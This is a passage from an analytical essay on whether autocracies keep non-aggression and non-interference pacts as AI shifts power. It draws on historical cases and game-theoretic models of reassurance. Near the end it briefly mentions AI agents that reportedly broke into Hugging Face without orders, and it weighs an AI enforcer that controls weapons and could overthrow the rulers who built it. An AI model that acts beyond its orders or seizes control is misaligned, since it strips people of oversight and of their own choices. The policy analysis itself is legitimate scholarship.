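A more worrying result is that power shifts made violation much more likely without clearly making renegotiation more likely. In the earlier examples, a weaker ruler could sometimes keep a growing partner loyal by offering him better terms, but there is little evidence from these alliances that states regularly managed to do so.

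Alliances between a major and a minor power, however, were less likely to break down than alliances between states of similar rank. This seems to contradict the finding that cartels work best among equals. One explanation is that the major power trades protection for something else, such as political support, and both sides know from the start that they are unequal. A pact between China and a Central Asian government might last for the same reason. Two equals would have no such arrangement if one of them pulled ahead.

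The study does not show whether a large shift is worse than a small one. Leeds and Savun recorded only whether a change passed their threshold, and they reached the same conclusion with thresholds from 5 to 30 per cent.

### Who signs a non-aggression pact

Leeds and Savun left out treaties that promise only non-aggression, which are closer to the pacts discussed here. Michaela Mattes and Greg Vonnahme examined 75 of these in a 2010 article, all between states that could have fought each other. They found that signatories had fewer military disputes, but that the effect weakened as the pacts aged. Other researchers have found that such pacts make no difference, or that more conflict follows them.

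These contradictions may come from differences in which states sign. Suppose there are 100 friendly pairs of states, each with a 1 per cent chance of a dispute in any year, and 100 hostile pairs, each with a 10 per cent chance, and that pacts have no effect. If 80 of the friendly pairs and 20 of the hostile ones sign, an average of 2.8 per cent of the signatory pairs will have a dispute each year, compared with 8.2 per cent of the others. The pacts will seem to have prevented two thirds of the disputes. If 20 friendly pairs and 80 hostile ones sign instead, the pacts will seem to have nearly tripled the number of disputes.

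States have signed non-aggression pacts both after rivalries ended and in periods when many feared war. Chicago Policy Review's *Why Do Former Rivals Form Non-Aggression Pacts?* reports that Yonatan Lupu and Paul Poast found states whose rivalry had ended were more than five times as likely to form such a pact. These states probably would have stayed at peace anyway. But of the 29 treaties in Lupu and Poast's data with "non-aggression" in the title, 22 date from 1925 to 1941, when much of Europe feared war. The Soviet Union signed twelve of these treaties and Nazi Germany six.

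In January 1934, Germany and Poland promised not to use force against each other for ten years. Germany's army was not ready for war, and Hitler wanted to prevent his neighbours from combining against him. Poland's leader, Józef Piłsudski, doubted that the peace would last even five years. The pact looked like a success for its first five years, but Hitler renounced it in April 1939 and invaded Poland that September. He behaved much like the ruler in the earlier example who has a growing lead and keeps the pact until his odds are better.

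### Which autocracies are more reliable

Using records of diplomatic events from 1990 to 2004, Mattes and Rodríguez (2014) found that single-party autocracies cooperated more than those dominated by one man or by the army. They argued that a party can hold its leader to account and make it harder for him to change policy suddenly. Cottiero and Haggard (2021) cite the study as evidence that authoritarian regimes act collectively.

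Chyzh (2014), in *Can You Trust a Dictator*, found that some autocracies may also have the constraints that make governments comply with treaties. Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, found that regimes dominated by a party have conflicts with one another about as rarely as democracies do.

A change in the groups that support a ruler can also endanger a pact. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel, 2009) covers alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001. When such a change occurred in a non-democracy, its alliances were more likely to end early, but in democracies it made no difference.

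AI could make an autocrat either more or less likely to keep a treaty. If it entrenched him, he would seldom lose his supporters to a rival, which would remove one common reason for abandoning a treaty. But if it also let him govern without his party, the party could no longer stop him from breaking his word. Nobody has studied a regime whose ruler was both entrenched and able to govern without his party.

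### Breaches that nobody counts

These studies mostly miss covert breaches. Leeds and Savun relied first on governments' public statements, so they counted an alliance as continuing if both members confirmed it was still in force, even if one had apparently violated it. By this rule, the Nkomati Accord would have counted as continuing after the discovery that South Africa was still supplying Mozambique's rebels. The rule makes sense for a study of when alliances end, but it doesn't measure how often members cheat.

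Leeds and Savun could not reliably establish which government was responsible when an alliance collapsed, because each had reason to blame the other. They therefore recorded only that a violation had occurred.

Studies of non-aggression pacts have a similar gap because they usually measure threats or uses of military force. They would not count a government bribing its partner's generals. They also miss some pacts, since collections of published treaties cannot include the private agreements among autocracies that IFES describes.

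The 75 per cent figure is therefore probably too optimistic for promises about subversion, which a ruler can break in secret. It is impossible to say by how much, because restraint is equally hard to observe. Governments seldom disclose that they considered a coup in a neighbouring country and decided against it.

### The three emperors and Lenin

In 1873 the emperors of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia made a pact in the spirit of Münchengrätz, known as the League of the Three Emperors. They agreed to consult when their interests clashed and to let nobody divide them over their shared principles, above all the defence of monarchy against revolution. The league broke down in 1878 after a dispute over Russia's gains in a war with the Ottoman Empire. The emperors renewed it by a secret treaty in June 1881, three months after revolutionaries had killed Tsar Alexander II.

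The new treaty required the three powers to stay neutral if one of them fought a fourth, with special conditions for a war against the Ottomans. It lapsed in 1887 because Austria-Hungary and Russia had fallen out over Bulgaria. In 1886, pro-Russian officers had kidnapped the Bulgarian prince, Alexander of Battenberg, who returned briefly but abdicated when the tsar refused to support him. The monarchs' solidarity evidently did not extend to the ruler of a small state outside the league. Germany and Russia then signed a separate treaty, but Germany declined to renew it in 1890, and by 1894 Russia had formed an alliance with France, a republic.

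Germany's lead in industry explains little of the league's collapse. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimates that Germany had 8.5 per cent of world manufacturing in 1880 and Russia 7.6 per cent. By 1913 Germany's share had grown to 14.8 per cent and Russia's to only 8.2 per cent, but the league had ended a quarter of a century earlier. It ended because of a quarrel over a third country, a factor missing from the earlier models of two rulers.

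Fear of a rival's growing strength mattered more, though it did not lead to war at first. German generals urged a preventive war against Russia in 1887, while Germany still had the advantage, but the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, refused. His successors were more willing to risk war in 1914, when they expected Russia to grow stronger.

Secrecy also did less damage than one might expect. In 1879 Bismarck secretly promised to defend Austria-Hungary against a Russian attack, and he kept his 1887 treaty with Russia secret from Vienna. But as far as anyone knows, Germany did not try to overthrow the tsar in the 27 years between the league's end and the First World War. In 1904 a court in Königsberg even put German socialists on trial for smuggling revolutionary writings into Russia.

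The war changed this. In March 1915 the German treasury approved two million marks for revolutionary propaganda in Russia. In the terms of the earlier model, the war had already destroyed the benefits of peace, so Germany had very little more to lose from a failed plot. If relations were worth 0.4 to Germany during the war and would be worth the same after a failure, any chance of success justified trying.

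Nicholas II abdicated in March 1917, mainly because his own capital and army had turned against him. In April, Germany let the exiled revolutionary Vladimir Lenin and about 30 companions cross its territory by train on their way from Switzerland to Russia. Germany was helping an opponent of the Provisional Government, which had already replaced the tsar. Lenin's party, the Bolsheviks, seized power in November and soon took Russia out of the war. Historians disagree about how much German money reached the Bolsheviks and how much difference it made.

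Soviet Russia, Germany's new partner, then turned on it. In the peace treaty of Brest-Litovsk, signed in March 1918, each side promised not to conduct agitation or propaganda against the other's government. Soviet diplomats in Berlin nevertheless helped German revolutionaries. Early in November, a Soviet courier's crate broke open at a Berlin railway station and revolutionary leaflets fell out. German officials had probably planted them, but the accusation of Soviet agitation was largely true. Germany expelled the Soviet ambassador on 5 November, four days before Kaiser Wilhelm II lost his throne. Germany's defeat in the war did more to bring him down than Soviet help for the revolutionaries, but he gained very little lasting benefit from Lenin's victory.

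### Russia and China since 2001

Russia and China signed a treaty of friendship on 16 July 2001. They promised not to use force against each other and to respect each other's choice of political system. Each also agreed to ban organisations on its territory that harmed the other's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity. The treaty had an initial term of 20 years and renews for five years at a time unless one side objects. Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping announced the first extension in June 2021.

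The balance between the two economies at first moved in Russia's favour. According to the World Bank, China's economy was about 4.4 times the size of Russia's in 2001 at market exchange rates. By 2008, high oil prices had helped to narrow the ratio to 2.8. The gap then widened. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund estimated that year's output at about $19.4 trillion for China and $2.5 trillion for Russia, a ratio of more than seven. Adjusting for lower prices in Russia reduces the ratio to between five and six.

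There is no public evidence that China has tried to replace Vladimir Putin. If a lead were enough to break a pact, China would probably have tried by now, or at least have tried to give him orders. In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow, which gave China an unusual opportunity to weaken Putin. China called the mutiny Russia's internal affair and said it supported Russia in keeping the country stable.

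But China has used its strength to bargain hard. It has bought Russian oil at a discount and spent years negotiating the terms of a new gas pipeline. In 2024 trade between the two countries made up about a third of Russia's foreign trade but only about 4 per cent of China's. This resembles the case in which the stronger state profits more from a dependent partner than from one whose regime has fallen, although Russia still makes its own decisions about war and peace.

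China also has good reasons not to attempt a plot. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that Russia had about 4,300 nuclear warheads in its military stockpile in 2025 and China about 600. Both governments regard the United States as a threat, so China has reason to want a stable and friendly Russia. Nobody has shown that China's wealth gives it a good chance of choosing who rules in Moscow, or that this wealth has done much to weaken Russia's ability to retaliate.

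The treaty has remained in force despite reports of Chinese hacking in Russia, so its survival does not prove that either side has kept every promise in it.

The theory of preventive war predicts that a declining Russia might have attacked China before China grew stronger. A rough calculation suggests that Russia did not attack because China's rise was too gradual. If each country's chance of winning a war equalled its share of their combined economic output, China's chance would have risen from about 73 per cent in 2008 to 88 per cent in 2025, an average of less than one percentage point a year. In Fearon's model, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a cost of war of 0.2, Russia would have attacked in 2008 only if it expected China's chance to jump to about 84 per cent the next year. Economic output is a poor guide to who would win a nuclear war, but the real cost of such a war would be far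 higher than the model assumes, which makes an attack even less attractive.

The treaty has not faced a change of regime either. Putin has been Russia's president or prime minister throughout, and China has changed leaders twice, both times within the same ruling party. A new Russian leader with different supporters could end the partnership even if China's lead grew no further.

### How fast power shifted

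These shifts were much slower than some forecasts for AI. Germany's manufacturing output grew from 1.1 to 1.8 times Russia's in 33 years, and China's economy took 17 years to go from 2.8 to more than seven times the size of Russia's. If one state's AI capability doubled every four months while its partner's stood still, it would match Germany's relative gain in under three months and China's in about six. A real partner would also make progress, so these are the shortest times at that pace, and a lead in AI may not become power over a regime as quickly. But Russia and China had years to settle their border, build pipelines and get used to their new positions. Two rulers whose relative strength changed that much between summits would have no comparable experience to draw on.

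None of these powers became immune to interference either, so even a partner that had fallen far behind could hope to retaliate against a plot with one of its own. Germany was able to fund revolutionaries in Russia in 1915, as the Soviets were in Germany three years later. Nuclear weapons now protect Russia and China from invasion, but Russia's security service still hunts for Chinese spies.

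## What could make a stronger ruler's promise believable

Russia does not have to take China's promises on trust, because it could still do China terrible damage. If one member of a pact gained a much larger lead in AI, its partner might have little to rely on except the stronger ruler's word. The stronger ruler would want to be believed, since a partner who doubts the promise may attack before the lead grows.

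Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), argue that greater power makes a state's threats more believable and its assurances less so. They asked a nationally representative sample of Americans to imagine a confrontation in which China made demands on the United States. When the scenario made China more powerful, respondents found its threats more credible but were less confident that it would hold back if the United States complied. They were more confident that it would hold back when the scenario gave China a record of restraint.

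How ordinary Americans imagine a crisis is weak evidence of how autocrats behave in one, but autocrats can learn from real cases. Before Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003, he asked several times for a promise that Washington would not try to bring down his government, and he got one. In 2011, under a different president, the United States joined a military campaign against his government, and rebels killed him that October. Cebul and colleagues say Washington arguably broke its word.

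### What an aggressor would pay to look harmless

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two problems they describe apply to any ruler with a large lead. He may gain far more from breaking his promise than any penalty would take from him (the power shift problem), and his aims may change after he makes it (the type shift problem).

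In the model, one state will soon gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the other must decide whether to attack first. The weaker state cannot tell whether the leading state is aggressive or restrained. A restrained state would gain nothing by destroying the other's independence. Suppose continued peace is worth 0 to both states, an early war is worth -1 to each, and exploiting the advantage is worth 5 to an aggressive leading state.

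The leader can reassure his partner by *tying his hands*, which means arranging to suffer a penalty if he breaks his promise. He might make the promise in public, so that his own people and foreign governments would hold it against him if he broke it. In this example, the penalty must be at least 5. If it is only 2, an aggressive leader will make the promise, wait for his advantage, break his word and still come out 3 ahead.

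Governments usually punish a state that breaks its promises by refusing to deal with it later, but a state that has become far more powerful than the others may hardly care. Patell and Guest think a bad reputation would still do the United States some harm, though probably not enough to deter it from breaking a promise.

A *sunk cost* is something the leader gives up now, whatever he does later, such as a disputed island or some of his missiles. It is poor evidence of sincerity because an aggressive leader has more reason to make the sacrifice than a restrained one. An aggressive leader who gives up m and is believed ends up with 5 − m. If he refuses and his partner attacks, he gets −1, so he will give up as much as 6. A restrained leader gains only by avoiding the war, so he will give up no more than 1. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the aggressive leader would therefore also deter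 the restrained one.

The result does not depend on these numbers. If exploiting the advantage is worth V and the losses from an early war are c, the aggressor will give up as much as V + c and the restrained leader as much as c, so the gap grows with V. A ruler who gives up an island may be sincere, or he may expect to retake it when he conquers the rest of the country.

*Instalment costs* are paid later but, like sunk costs, do not depend on what the leader does. For example, he might agree to finance a joint border commission for 20 years. An aggressor would also agree to these payments in order to be left alone until he was ready to attack.

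Patell and Guest see more promise in *reducible costs*, such as a deposit, which the leader pays at the start and recovers if he keeps his word. A deposit gives even an aggressive leader a reason to do so if he would lose at least as much by breaking his word as he could gain. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth 5. It doesn't show whether a leader is aggressive, since both kinds of leader would pay it to avoid a war.

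None of these measures has to remove all doubt. Suppose the weaker ruler thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible and a 50 per cent chance that his partner will get it if it is, and is certain that his partner would use it against him. He then thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that his partner will remove him. With the usual stakes, he should act first if a plot has more than a 27 per cent chance of success. If his partner's promises convince him that the chance of the advantage being used against him is only 50 per cent, the threshold rises to 41 per cent, which could be enough to prevent an attack.

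The reassurance may also need to last only until the weaker side catches up. But as the lead grows, there is less uncertainty about whether the stronger ruler could remove the weaker one. Once the weaker ruler can see that his partner has the means to remove him, he can only hope that his partner doesn't intend to.

### Deposits held abroad

In an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold money or other assets that the stronger ruler would forfeit if he broke his promise.

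It is hard to decide when the leader should get back the assets he places abroad. If the agreement returns them on a fixed date, he can wait and attack the day after. Patell and Guest suggest using computer chips, because he could leave them in a foreign country indefinitely and still use them over a network. If he attacked his partner, the host could seize or destroy them. Alternatively, the host could return the assets some years after the leader's AI reached an agreed level, which would at least give the weaker state a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

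Economic growth could also weaken the deposit as a guarantee. $200 billion is about 1 per cent of China's yearly output. If AI made the Chinese economy ten times larger, it would be 0.1 per cent, and losing it would hurt far less. The leader could add to the deposit as his economy grew, or deposit something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical objects. An autocrat might well value the imperial treasures in Beijing more than money, but it is less clear that he would value them more than control of a neighbouring state.

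Escrow also deters open attacks better than secret plots, because the host must know that the leader has broken his promise. Suppose a leader's plot has a 60 per cent chance of success, with v = 1.5 and h = 0.4 as before. Trying it would gain him an average of 0.06 per period. If the host always discovered the breach, losing a deposit worth slightly more than 0.06 per period would deter him. If the host could establish his guilt only one time in five, the deposit would have to be worth 0.3. At the same detection rate, a larger lead that raised his chance of success to 90 per cent would raise the required deposit to 1.95, almost twice what the pact is worth to him.

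He might also take the assets back by force. Patell and Guest point out that the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so he would have to strike his partner and the host at the same time. That is harder than attacking one country, but a ruler far enough ahead might manage it. China and Russia would struggle to find a suitable host. A small Central Asian government could not hold out against either of them for long, and they would hardly trust an American ally with the chips. If those chips also ran the stronger ruler's police systems, the host could threaten his rule by switching the chips off.

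### Removing the option

The leader could try to make a breach impossible rather than harmful to himself. Patell and Guest call such measures *foreclosure guarantees*. He could build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, or AI that has them but refuses to use them against another state, even if he orders it to.

An inexpensive first step would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the document that sets out how a developer wants its models to behave. This would give some evidence of the leader's intentions but not guarantee much, because developers cannot yet make models follow such documents reliably. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can also cheaply stop it from refusing requests. The partner would therefore have to check the original model and make sure nobody had altered it since.

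He would also have to be sure that no other model was hidden in a secret data centre. Even harmless-looking AI could help invent a weapon that worked without AI. And if one generation of AI helps to build the next, the guarantee has to carry over from each model to its successor, and nobody knows how to ensure that. Patell and Guest add that a guarantee nobody could change would also be dangerous, since engineers might need to correct the system's aims, and someone could use the same method to make worse principles permanent.

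An autocrat would have a more basic objection to a guarantee of this kind. One reason for him to replace soldiers and policemen with AI is that people sometimes refuse orders, and the guarantee would require the AI to refuse some too. He would want a system that obeyed every order at home but refused to write to his partner's officers. Yet monitoring his own officers and subverting his partner's require much the same skills. A system that can identify disloyal colonels in one army can probably find them in another.

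*Active shields*, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that work only in defence. A missile might have a lock that opens only after an enemy attack. The United States already uses locks to prevent anyone from firing its nuclear weapons without authorisation, although they restrain individual officers and not the state.

Weapons with built-in locks would reassure a partner only if they made up a large part of the leader's arsenal and the partner knew that the leader could neither remove the locks nor build unlocked replacements. A lock that opens only when the leader is attacked would also have to withstand deception, because the leader might fake an attack and the partner might try to hide a real one. A geographical limit would be easier to agree on, because a missile that shuts down over the partner's territory only has to detect its own location.

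Missile shields of this kind could reassure a ruler who feared invasion. They would do little for one who feared a coup, because the stronger ruler could plot against him with messages, bribes or software, which the shields would not stop.

Patell and Guest's other proposal, *automatic degradation*, would lock or destroy some of the leader's own assets if he attacked. For example, a switch might cut the power to his military data centres. They find a rough precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party complained of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. The sanctions returned in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise this, so even an automatic penalty may need other governments to carry it out.

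A switch wired into the data centres would not have this weakness and would protect the leader's partner from a coup, but it would make a coup against the leader himself easier. Anyone who could fake evidence of an attack could shut down the systems that kept him in power.

### Who could punish an autocrat?

Many of Patell and Guest's more practical proposals rely on American institutions. Congress could demand a larger say before any attack and earlier notice of covert operations. The government could appoint officials with a record of caution and publish rules for its use of AI. They admit that these would be weak safeguards on their own. For example, American law already lets a president hide some covert operations from most of Congress.

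How believable an autocrat's promise is depends on whether anyone in his country could punish him for breaking it, and whether foreigners could see this. He could set up institutions that appear to constrain him but don't. For example, he could dismiss a cautious general as soon as the general objects.

Political scientists call the punishment a leader suffers at home for going back on a public statement an *audience cost*. Voters can impose this cost by removing a leader, which is why political scientists long assumed that democracies were much better at creating it. Some autocrats also depend on people who can remove them. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him only once they had the secret police and most of the party leadership on their side, and he could not stop them because he did not control the police himself. Argentina's military junta replaced three of its presidents between 1976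 and 1983.

Such elites can restrain a ruler if they can talk to one another safely and expect to keep their positions after he is gone. A personal dictator prevents both by controlling the security service, which makes his ministers afraid to talk, and by filling high offices with relatives and followers who would lose their positions if he lost power.

Records of military disputes from 1946 to 1999 suggest that other governments took threats by personal dictators less seriously than threats by other regimes. After allowing for military strength, distance and other factors, states responded with military action to about 48 per cent of threats or uses of force by personal dictatorships, compared with about 37 per cent for military regimes and 27 per cent for both single-party regimes and democracies. However, Downes and Sechser (2012) found in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility* that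 the data sets behind such comparisons contain few successful threats by democracies, so matching democracies is weaker evidence that single-party regimes' threats are credible.

A legislature might also help. *Keep Your Enemies Closer* argues that even an autocracy's legislature can create audience costs if there is competition for its seats. There is little real competition for seats in China's or Russia's legislature. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) finds that a free press and rules for appointing or removing the executive also matter. A ruler who has abolished these checks has made his promises harder to believe.

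Even a strong party committee might not enforce a promise of non-interference. The evidence on audience costs mostly concerns threats. A party may punish a leader who embarrasses it by backing down from a threat, but it has much less reason to punish one who has secretly installed a friendly government next door. Patell and Guest have the same doubt about American voters, who might forgive a broken promise to an adversary if the United States benefited. The party is more likely to punish a plot that fails, but failure would hurt the ruler anyway.

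AI could weaken even this restraint. If a ruler's systems read every message between members of his central committee, the members could not organise against him as Khrushchev's colleagues did. Foreigners may notice this before his colleagues do, and start treating a one-party state as a personal dictatorship.

Even a sincere ruler may be succeeded by someone who breaks his promise. Putin turned 74 in October 2026, and Xi is 73. In Patell and Guest's model, the weaker state refrains from attacking only if the chance that a restrained leader becomes aggressive is no greater than what the weaker state would lose by attacking divided by what it would lose if he exploited his advantage. If those losses are 1 and 10, the limit is 10 per cent. If there is a 3 per cent chance each year that the ruler either changes his mind or gives way to an aggressive successor, the cumulative chance passes 10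 per cent in the fourth year.

An autocrat might reassure his partner by naming a moderate heir. But the heir would have good reason to seem moderate until he took over, and naming a successor early may create a rival. A party with settled rules for choosing its leaders could make a more believable promise, although such rules can change quickly, as when China removed the two-term limit on its presidency in 2018.

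### Keeping the lead small

If promises are hard to believe after one side has pulled ahead, the partners could try to stay roughly level. They could share their technology, limit their computing power or agree to advance at the same pace.

Sharing models has one clear advantage over a promise, because the leader cannot take back a model once his partner has copied it. In the earlier example, sharing enough to cut a fourfold advantage to twofold would lower the leader's chance of overthrowing his partner from 31 to 18 per cent. But models become outdated quickly, so the leader would have to keep sharing. If the leader's capability doubles every four months and the partner cannot improve what he has received, even a perfect copy leaves the partner at half the leader's level after four months and a quarter after eight.

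The partner would also learn from each gift how the leader builds his systems and perhaps how to defeat them. The leader would know the weaknesses of any donated software the partner installed in his ministries, and could have planted some of them. A cautious partner might study a donated model but refuse to let it run his police, and the model would then do less to protect him.

A limit on computing power would be easier to check than one on software, because large data centres are hard to hide. The partners could count chips, or fit them with devices that restrict what the chips can do. Patell and Guest report that the hardware for flexible restrictions might take several years to develop. A count would also show each ruler where his partner's data centres were and how much each one mattered, which would help him sabotage them.

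A limit on computing power would slow the growth of a lead without stopping it. Suppose AI capability doubles every four months, with half of that progress coming from more computing power and half from better software. Freezing computing power would lengthen the doubling time to eight months. If one ruler kept improving his software while his partner's stood still, his AI would be four times as capable after 16 months.

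If the partners agreed on a common pace, each would promise not to build or use AI above a certain level until the other was ready. To check this, they would have to test each other's most advanced systems, including any they used against spies. The lagging partner would learn how far behind it was, which might alarm it more than not knowing. The leading partner would have to give up real gains and would be most tempted to cheat just before a breakthrough.

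Other proposals rely less on trust. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. He thinks promises alone would be too weak because the two countries trust each other so little. He would combine them with better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling far behind and, above all, resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down.

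Resilience is very useful to the weaker member of a pact because he doesn't have to know what his partner intends. He could keep human officers alongside his AI systems, use software from several sources, and spread command of the palace guard among men who dislike one another. These precautions would make a coup harder, whatever the stronger ruler had promised. But some ways of building resilience conflict with limits on AI. For example, Mazarr recommends hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make it much harder for a partner to count the chips in them. If the stronger ruler took the same precautions, he would also become safer, and his partner might fear that he was about to become invulnerable.

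Of these remedies, resilience and sharing seem most likely to help while the gap is modest. Once one side is far ahead, it can probably get round the other's defences, and it has less reason to share.

### Letting machines enforce the deal

The most ambitious remedy is to create an enforcer, which pacts between states have always lacked. Citizens can rely on contracts because the state punishes those who break them. Governments have occasionally set up a power above themselves, as when the American states formed a federal government or European countries gave some of their powers to the European Union. But rival great powers have never all trusted an institution with enough force to control them.

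Some people think AI could make a stronger ruler's promise believable. The argument starts from Fearon's point that both sides could do better by settling than by fighting. For instance, if one ruler had an 80 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what is in dispute, both sides would be better off with any settlement that gave him between 64 and 84 per cent of it. But they have no way to rely on such a settlement.

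The rulers could jointly train an AI system to enforce the pact, inspect it as they built it, and keep its weights in joint custody. They would then give it control of enough weapons to stop any of them from breaking the pact. It would have no heir or term of office, and if the engineers built it well, it would still apply the same rules in a hundred years. The rulers would not need to trust each other's character or worry about each other's successors.

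Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could preserve a detailed description of an institution's aims without error and pursue them competently for millions of years, perhaps much longer. If most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such an institution and let it defend itself, outsiders might never be able to overturn it.

Human rulers would not have to understand every detail, because by the time this became possible, each might already depend on AI to run his army and economy, and his own systems could negotiate the terms and explain why they were better than the alternative. The enforcer would only need to seem safer than a preventive war, or than waiting while a rival became impossible to resist. A first agreement might cover a few weapons. If it worked, the rulers would have good reason to extend it, since a ruler satisfied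 with his share would rather make that share permanent than defend it every year.

This would answer both of Patell and Guest's objections. If the enforcer controlled the necessary force, the leader could not exploit his advantage, even if his aims changed. Such a settlement could turn a fragile non-interference pact into a regime guarantee with no end date.

The argument does not show that such a settlement would be good for anyone except the people who sign it. The settlement would reflect the balance of power when it was signed. If the AI systems that negotiated it were personally loyal to the rulers, those systems could divide the countries' wealth among a few men and protect that division from foreign enemies and the countries' own populations. A bad ruler would then no longer have to fear his neighbours, generals or people, and might even choose which of his descendants would inherit.

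Verification is probably the weakest part of the proposal. Nobody can yet tell how a model will behave in every situation by examining its weights, and one side could plant a flaw in a jointly trained model. The tools for finding flaws would need checking too. Supporters reply that law and treaties have often worked although nobody could read the other side's mind, and that capable AI systems could inspect one another much more closely than human negotiators can. That is a fair point between equals, but if one ruler's AI is far better, the weaker ruler's inspectors may miss the flaw that the stronger ruler wants to hide. The stronger ruler would then control the enforcer, along with the weapons the weaker ruler had handed over.

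Even an honest enforcer would frighten an autocrat. To stop the stronger ruler, the machine would have to be able to defeat him, so it could also overthrow him. A ruler considering whether to entrust his missiles to AI would surely remember the agents that broke into Hugging Face without orders. He might accept the risk if the alternative looked worse, but rulers who have spent their careers making sure nobody else could command their troops would find it hard to accept.

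The rulers would also have to survive until such a system was ready. Suppose that takes six years, and there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one of them attacks or plots against the other. The chance that the pact fails before the system is ready is then about 26 per cent. If rapid progress in AI raised the yearly risk to 15 per cent, the chance of failure over the six years would be about 62 per cent.

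The prospect of a permanent settlement could raise that risk. If the terms will reflect the balance of power on the day of signing, each ruler has a strong reason to improve his position beforehand. For a ruler with an annual discount factor of 0.9, increasing his permanent share from 60 to 70 per cent is worth as much as getting everything in dispute for one year. He might speed up his AI programme, sabotage his partner's, or delay the talks while his lead grows. His partner would have to choose between signing early on poor terms, before anyone knew if the enforcer could be trusted, and waiting for a better system but negotiating from a weaker position.
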